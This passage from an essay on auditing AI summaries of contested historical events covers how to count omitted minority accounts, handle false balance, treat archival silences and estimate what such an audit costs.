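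A single event like this is not enough to draw conclusions about a model, because one more minority account in the summary would raise that group's survival rate by 14 points. A real audit would average over repeated summaries, so that an account stated in three of ten runs counts as 0.3. It would also pool results from many events, and it would have to compare accounts of similar relevance.

### Could the models serve as overlapping lists?

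The specialists' list of accounts may be incomplete. Each model's answer is also a list of accounts, so the overlapping-lists formula that analysts used to estimate Peru's undocumented deaths seems like a way to estimate how many accounts are missing.

Suppose two models each state six of the 12 accounts. If their omissions were independent, the models would share three accounts on average, and with that overlap the formula would give the correct total, 6 × 6 / 3 = 12. But models learn from much of the same text and tend to miss the same things. Pan and colleagues found 206 questions on which none of 32 models gave every account. If the two models shared five accounts instead of three, the estimate would be 6 × 6 / 5 = 7.2. Together they would have stated seven, so the estimate would imply that almost nothing was missing when five accounts were. Adding more models would help only if they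 had learned from different material.

Lists from rival specialists can instead make the estimate too high, because they will overlap too little if each specialist neglects what the other's tradition emphasizes. If each list has eight accounts and two are in common, the formula gives 32. Unlike killings, accounts also have no natural unit, since a panel could split one account into three or merge three into one.

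A simpler check is to consult more specialists. If a third and a fourth each contribute several new accounts, the list is probably still far from complete. If they contribute none, that is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete, provided they come from different traditions.

### Which accounts deserve space?

A short summary can't include every account on the list, so someone has to decide which omissions count as failures. Wikipedia has a rule for this called due weight. An article should represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not their popularity with the public or with editors. Views held by tiny minorities usually appear only in articles about those views. When reputable sources of similar prominence contradict one another, the article should describe both sides.

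Due weight is meant to prevent false balance. Wikipedia gives the example of a sentence saying that, according to Simon Wiesenthal, the Holocaust was a program of extermination, but David Irving disputes this. Because the sentence names one person on each side, it makes an overwhelming consensus look like a disagreement between two people.

An audit that treated every omission as a loss would reward this kind of sentence, so discredited accounts need a different rule. A summary passes if it omits such an account or includes it with the evidence against it. It fails if it presents the account as a credible alternative. Creanga and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want summaries to report conflicting casualty figures without implying that the figures are equally valid, and they warn of false balance when one version is "demonstrably pseudohistorical".

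Suppose that two of the 12 accounts in the invented case are discredited, and that the summary states one of them without warning. The audit would then record a survival rate of 3/10, or 30%, for the other accounts and one case of false balance. The same summary scored 33% under the simple count, which included the discredited account among its four successes.

#### When the specialists share a silence

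One could object that due weight relies on the sources in which a silence may have formed. An editor who gave the Haitian Revolution as much space as Western historians once gave it would have followed the rule and repeated their dismissal. Consulting a wider range of opinion at the time wouldn't have helped much. In a passage that History News Network quotes, Trouillot argues that not even "the extreme political left in France or in England" had a way to make sense of the revolution. Sui and colleagues attribute a broader version of the objection to Saidiya Hartman, that demanding factual rigor favors authorized accounts because they have the most documents behind them, and dismisses people whose lives nobody documented.

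The objection is right about counting documents, and the panel should keep the number of sources separate from the quality of the evidence. It should also consider what the record could have preserved. Guatemala's newspapers could not report most rural killings in 1982, so the lack of a newspaper report is weak evidence against a villager who describes a massacre.

This doesn't justify Holocaust denial, which contradicts a huge amount of surviving evidence. The villager's account only lacks documents, in a case where few would exist. Deniers may present themselves as a silenced minority, but that claim doesn't explain the evidence.

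Some cases will remain hard because governments do destroy records, and anyone can claim that the proof of a story was among them. The panel could reasonably rate such an account as weak instead of discredited if there is independent evidence of the destruction. Without that evidence, the missing proof shouldn't count in the account's favor.

The panel's members may still all share a blind spot. Publishing the list, the ratings and the grades would at least let others add an account or dispute a rating and recalculate the results. For the same reason, the audit should report survival separately for each rating rather than as one combined score.

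#### A minimum for each account

Equal Coverage gives a summary a higher score when each account gets about the same space, which is too much for a weak account. Strict proportionality can leave a well-supported minority account with half a sentence or nothing. A reasonable compromise is to require the summary to state every relevant account rated well supported or open, with attribution and grounds, and to divide the remaining space by prominence. This may be impossible in 50 words, in which case the summary should at least tell readers that a dispute exists. The human baseline would show how much more is feasible.

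*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) claims that "Generative AI can never be representative". If that is true, no formula for dividing a summary's space will make it fair to everyone. It would still be worth knowing which accounts a summary leaves out, and the audit can measure that without assuming a perfectly representative summary exists.

### What the audit would cost

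A small audit of one model and one event, with two prompts, three languages, two lengths and ten runs of each combination, produces 120 summaries. If two readers each spend ten minutes grading every summary, the grading takes 40 hours of their combined time.

For the baseline, five historians could write a summary for each combination of language and length, 30 in all. This would take up to 60 hours if each summary took no more than two hours, the limit that Liu and colleagues set for their summaries of news stories. Grading these summaries would take another ten hours, bringing the total to about 110, not counting the work of listing the accounts and tracing their sources.

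That earlier work may well take longer. Sui and colleagues describe reconstructing archival gaps as labor-intensive because it requires close reading of dense records. Pan and colleagues had to verify only short factual disagreements, but just 13% of their candidate questions remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of each account's survival rate. If an account appears in five of ten summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%. Pooling results across prompts or events would narrow the interval but could hide differences between them.

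The grades will go out of date when the developer replaces the model. The list, the evidence ratings and the human summaries will stay usable much longer, so testing the next model on the same event would require only the 40 hours of grading and a new check of what the search retrieved. Model judges might reduce this work further, but they are poor at detecting omissions, so people would have to check a good share of their grades.

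### Accounts the audit can't find

Some accounts are missing because the communities they belong to chose to withhold them. The Society of American Archivists' entry on *archival silence* lists this as one cause of silence. If specialists know of such an account, they should mark it as withheld and leave it out of the survival rate, because a model hasn't failed when it omits a story its owners never released.

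A larger limitation is that the audit can measure only the loss of accounts the panel knows. If eight more accounts of the invented massacre once existed and nobody recorded them, the true survival rate would be 4/20, or 20%. The 33% is therefore an upper limit, and the auditors can't tell how far above the true rate it is.

Sui and colleagues distinguish between known unknowns, where researchers can see a gap and try to fill it, and unknown unknowns, where nobody has noticed the gap. They tested models only on the first kind. Using documents that OLMo-2 had apparently not seen, they built timelines for 156 little-known people, hid one event at a time, and asked models to reconstruct it. A version of GPT-5 did best, reconstructing 59.7% of events closely enough to count as correct. The models were given the rest of the timeline and a marker where the event was missing, but auditors have no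 such marker for an account that nobody remembers.

Even a correct reconstruction wouldn't count as a surviving account, because it can't be traced to anyone who gave it. It could still help historians decide where to search. If a model's reconstruction indicates that a person was probably in a certain prison in a certain year, they can look for that prison's register.
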